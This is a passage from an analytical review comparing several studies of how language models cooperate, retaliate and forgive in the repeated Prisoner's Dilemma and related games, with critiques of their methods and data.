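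That range pools ten games, only four of which are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the models didn't all face the same partners. Sixteen mostly smaller models played each other as well as fixed rules such as tit-for-tat, while nine larger ones played only the fixed rules. A small model's low average may therefore partly reflect the defectors it met. Rates calculated separately according to the partner's last move partly correct for the difference in partners, but they also pool the ten games.

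| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 8.8% | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
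| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

GPT-5.4 cooperated 64.8% of the time after a partner's cooperation and 4.8% after a defection. For GPT-5.3 the figures were 34.0% and 1.8%.

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat both defect straight after a partner's defection, but they differ in what they do once the partner has gone back to cooperating. Affonso compares the Gemini 3 models to grim trigger, calling them "grudge-holders", because they almost never cooperated straight after a defection, and classes the Claude models, which did so slightly more often, as close to tit-for-tat. These rates don't isolate how the models respond when a partner returns to cooperating. The gap is also tiny, since Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated straight after about 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after about 5 of 181.

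How often a model cooperates after its partner cooperates is more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 92.8% of the time, so it can rarely have kept punishing a partner that had returned to cooperating. Gemini 3 Pro did so 77.5% of the time and may have kept punishing more often, but some of its defections came from the last round, where it always defected.

That last-round defection is the clearest difference between the models. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most ninth rounds but always defected in the tenth, when its partner could no longer punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated as often in the tenth round as in the ninth. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but accepts that it may just not apply backward induction. Affonso also reports that Anthropic's larger models always cooperated with an unconditional cooperator, although defecting would have gained them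 2 more points a round.

Pal and colleagues had their five models play each other for ten rounds. When the prompt said "at least" ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When it said exactly ten, GPT-5 defected only in the last round of each game. The other four still cooperated in every round, although defecting in the last one would have raised their payoff without risking retaliation.

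### When the future shrinks

A model that weighs future rounds should cooperate less as the chance of another round falls. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested this in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* with seven evolutionary tournaments. In most of them, two models and ten other strategies began with two copies each. Every copy played every other copy, and successful strategies gained copies over five phases. The prompt included the chance that the match would end after each round, along with instructions to maximise total score and explain the reasoning before each move.

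The newer pair of models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, cooperated at these rates:

| Chance of ending after each round | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.6% | 85.2% |
| 25% | 87.1% | 76.8% |
| 75% | 95.7% | 2.2% |

A 75% chance of ending means δ = 0.25, well below the 1/2 required for even grim trigger to sustain cooperation. Gemini almost stopped cooperating and grew from 2 copies to 16 out of 24. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than before and had died out by the third phase. In one match it mentioned the 75% chance of ending and still cooperated, on the grounds that cooperating could build trust.

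Pal and colleagues also found that as the stated chance of ending rose from 1% to 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 didn't change. Not adjusting didn't hurt Llama, because it played grim trigger whenever the prompt gave a chance of ending, and grim trigger is still just enough to deter defection at 50%. Claude's Forgiver strategy doesn't deter defection at 50%.

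Payne and Alloui-Cros's results also show models defecting first. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in only 70% of its moves against grim trigger when the match had a 10% chance of ending after each round. Grim trigger never defects first, so Gemini must have done so whenever cooperation broke down. After defecting against a partner who cooperated, Gemini cooperated in the next round only 20% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-4o mini. No strategy in the field always cooperated, so we can't tell how long either model would have kept exploiting one that did.

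One of the ten other rules was a Bayesian player, which assumed its partner was a tit-for-tat player, a grim player, an unconditional cooperator or an unconditional defector. It updated the probability of each type after each move and played the best reply to the most likely one. In the 10% tournament with the newer models, it grew from 2 copies to 7, more than either model. It apparently did little testing, since in a later tournament it cooperated after 99.6% of rounds of mutual cooperation.

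That later tournament added Claude 3 Haiku and removed all the classic rules except the Bayesian and random players. After rounds in which they cooperated and their partner defected, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9%. Claude's rate is well above the 26% of defections that generous tit-for-tat can safely forgive at δ = 0.9. If its rates held in a long match, a partner would average about 3.06 points a round by always defecting and 2.94 by always cooperating. Claude 3 Haiku therefore forgave slightly too often to make constant cooperation the better choice for its partner. The difference is small because it was less forgiving after mutual defection.

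Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that language models are highly competitive, partly because the models almost always survived. But survival was easy because the researchers rounded the number of copies of each rule. A rule with two copies had to score about 12% above the average to gain a third, or about 13% below it to lose one. This helps explain why one tournament with a 25% chance of ending produced no change. They also ran each tournament only once. GPT-4o mini's collapse when the chance of ending was 75% is too large to be a rounding effect, but the smaller gains and losses mean little.

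*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* used a much larger field of 240 classic rules. Matches either lasted 50 rounds, which the players knew, or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The models were nice, retaliated and forgave some defections. They often settled into mutual cooperation with highly cooperative rules and started defecting against rules that defected a lot.

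These results deserve less weight than the size of the field suggests. The paper doesn't name the models, and it measures success partly by matches won, which is a poor guide to points. It compares the models with ten people, and states both that the models adapted faster than the people did to a change in the partner's strategy and that they adapted more slowly. It also reports that the models cooperated 81% of the time against fixed strategies and averaged 4.25 points. A player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.4 points, so the two figures can't describe the same rounds.

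### New partners and their records

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models cooperate more with a stranger when they have a record of how that stranger treated others. It also tested three other ways of supporting cooperation. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other social dilemmas, with instructions to maximise their own points.

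In a single round, all the models except GPT-4o nearly always defected. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved under each arrangement, averaged over the four games. Zero means everyone defects, and 100% means everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Share of the gain |
|---|---|
| Single round | 7% |
| Same partner, 80% chance of another round | 59% |
| New partner each round, with the partner's record | 32% |
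| The same, with the records of the partner's past partners too | 23% |
| A mediator that can play for those who delegate to it | 70% |
| Contracts that pay players for particular moves | 80% |

Records of a partner's past moves encouraged cooperation much less than repeated play did. The models even cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. More detailed records made the results slightly worse, although in theory they should help a player tell an unprovoked defection from a justified punishment. Mediators and contracts worked best, but Axelrod's version of the game rules them out.

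Repetition worked better when the mix of models could change. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever model earned the most, the share of the gain rose from 59% to 99%. The same process made cooperation in single-round games even rarer. GPT-4o did badly in most settings, partly because it sometimes chose at random to stay unpredictable, even after identifying the best move.

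Changing δ between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference to how the models played with the same partner. This is consistent with Gemini's sharp response to a 75% chance of ending, because cooperation can be an equilibrium at every δ from 0.7 to 0.9.

### Longer memory

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, found that showing language models more past rounds often makes them less cooperative. (A different Liu and colleagues proposed repeated policy regret.) Seven open models played copies of themselves in four games, with a 99% chance of another round and a limit of 500 rounds. The prompt showed between 0 and 80 past rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the number of rounds shown increased.

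The Prisoner's Dilemma was mostly an exception. Five of the seven models cooperated in at least 99.9% of rounds whenever they could see any history. Mistral-7B's cooperation rate fell from 97% with two visible rounds to 85% with 80. Only GPT-OSS-20B's rate fell sharply, from 92% with two visible rounds to 36% with five and 21% with 80.

Since both players were copies of GPT-OSS-20B, the collapse must have begun with a defection by the model itself. The researchers let the models' answers vary randomly, so occasional stray defections are to be expected, and they have the same effect as noise. Liu and colleagues argue that a long record prompts further retaliation because it keeps each defection and the retaliation for it in view. A short record leaves out older rounds, so the model can no longer respond to them.

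They tested this explanation in a trust game by replacing 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented ones in which both players cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, so the record's content mattered, not just its length. Asking models to reason before moving often made cooperation decline further.

Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from another game. It then cooperated in practically every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, however long the record of play. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, and the trained model played only against copies of itself. The results therefore don't show whether it learned to value future rounds or became an unconditional cooperator that any partner could exploit. The same uncertainty applies to the five models that cooperated almost perfectly.

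Playing against a copy may also affect how much a model cooperates. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and found that the models cooperated with apparent copies because they expected a copy to choose as they did. The models cooperated just as much with strangers whose choices seemed equally correlated with their own.

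### Reciting a famous game

The Prisoner's Dilemma and tit-for-tat appear in many texts, so a model may be repeating its training data. Payne and Alloui-Cros think this can't explain their results, because their matches ended at random, some opponents were other language models, and models presumably trained on the same literature played differently from one another.

I don't find this fully convincing.

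A model could know the advice "cooperate and reciprocate" and apply it to any opponent, and two models could learn different lessons from the same books. GPT-4o mini cooperated even when the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round, so it seems to have applied familiar advice where it no longer holds. Gemini's switch to defection is better evidence that it responded to the chance of ending, although textbooks also recommend defection in a single-round game.

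Disguising the game is a more direct check. Pal and colleagues never mentioned cooperation, defection or the Prisoner's Dilemma, and their models still cooperated and produced close versions of well-known rules. The models therefore didn't need the game's name, but they may have recognised the game from its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are almost as famous.

Pal and colleagues also used less familiar payoffs: 10 for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating with a defector, 10 + x for defecting on a cooperator and x for mutual defection. As x rose, most models cooperated less, and GPT-5 came close to unconditional defection at the highest values. Claude Sonnet 4 kept playing Forgiver at every value below 10, the point at which mutual cooperation gives the pair no more than mutual defection. It is hard to explain GPT-5's adjustment as recitation, though recitation could easily explain why Claude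 didn't adjust.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) disguises the game further by calling the moves blue and yellow and setting T at 4. But its prompt also tells the model that it is a human with limited ability to work out optimal strategies, so the study tests how well models imitate people rather than how they play by default.

Other games provide indirect evidence. The models Tewolde and colleagues tested did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and those Liu and colleagues tested were far more stable in it than in the other three games. Tewolde and colleagues suspect the reason is the game's simplicity or its frequency in the training data. If the reason is its frequency, these studies overstate how well models would cooperate in a real dilemma that doesn't look like the textbook one. The reason matters less to someone playing the textbook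 game against a model, because retaliation lowers that player's score just as much whether the model recites it or reasons its way to it.

### The same model, different play

Studies disagree about how even the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, plays. In Pal and colleagues' study, it played generous tit-for-tat or grim trigger, depending on whether the prompt stated a chance that the game would end. In Liu and colleagues' study, it cooperated almost perfectly with copies of itself. In Affonso's study, it cooperated 14% of the time after its partner cooperated and 22% after its partner defected, which is the reverse of reciprocity.

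A known last round doesn't explain this, because Llama also cooperated throughout Pal and colleagues' games of exactly ten rounds. Part of the explanation may be that Affonso's figures include other games, and that the prompts shuffled the options. According to Affonso's notes, the letter for cooperation could change between rounds. A model that followed the letters in the record instead of their meaning would then look unresponsive or even perverse.

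Small changes in wording can matter more than the choice of model. Pal and colleagues added one sentence at a time to their prompt:

- "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" turned all five models into unconditional defectors, or nearly so.
- "Maximize your own number of points" did the same to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the original prompt already said that the reward was the total number of points.
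- "Be a saint" turned every model except Llama into an unconditional cooperator.

The second result is puzzling because Tewolde and colleagues also told their models to maximise points, as did Payne and Alloui-Cros, and those models cooperated in long games. Pal and colleagues asked for only a letter, while the other teams usually asked for reasoning first. This difference can't fully explain the result, because Gemini 3 Flash cooperated just as well without reasoning in Tewolde and colleagues' repeated games.

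The main unknown for a player considering a test defection is therefore what instructions its partner has been given. Without special instructions, none of Pal and colleagues' five models cooperated unconditionally when there was anything to gain by defecting, so a test would have found no unconditional cooperator to exploit. A model told by its owner to be generous could be worth exploiting, but its first moves would look the same as those of GPT-4o, which never forgave a defection.

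Cooperation also varies widely between versions of a model. In Affonso's data, it fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Model size complicates the comparison, since the full GPT-5 cooperated until the last round in Pal and colleagues' games, while GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all in Affonso's. The newest models in these studies date from early 2026. Because cooperation can change so much from one version to the next, the results are a weak guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would treat an unknown partner.
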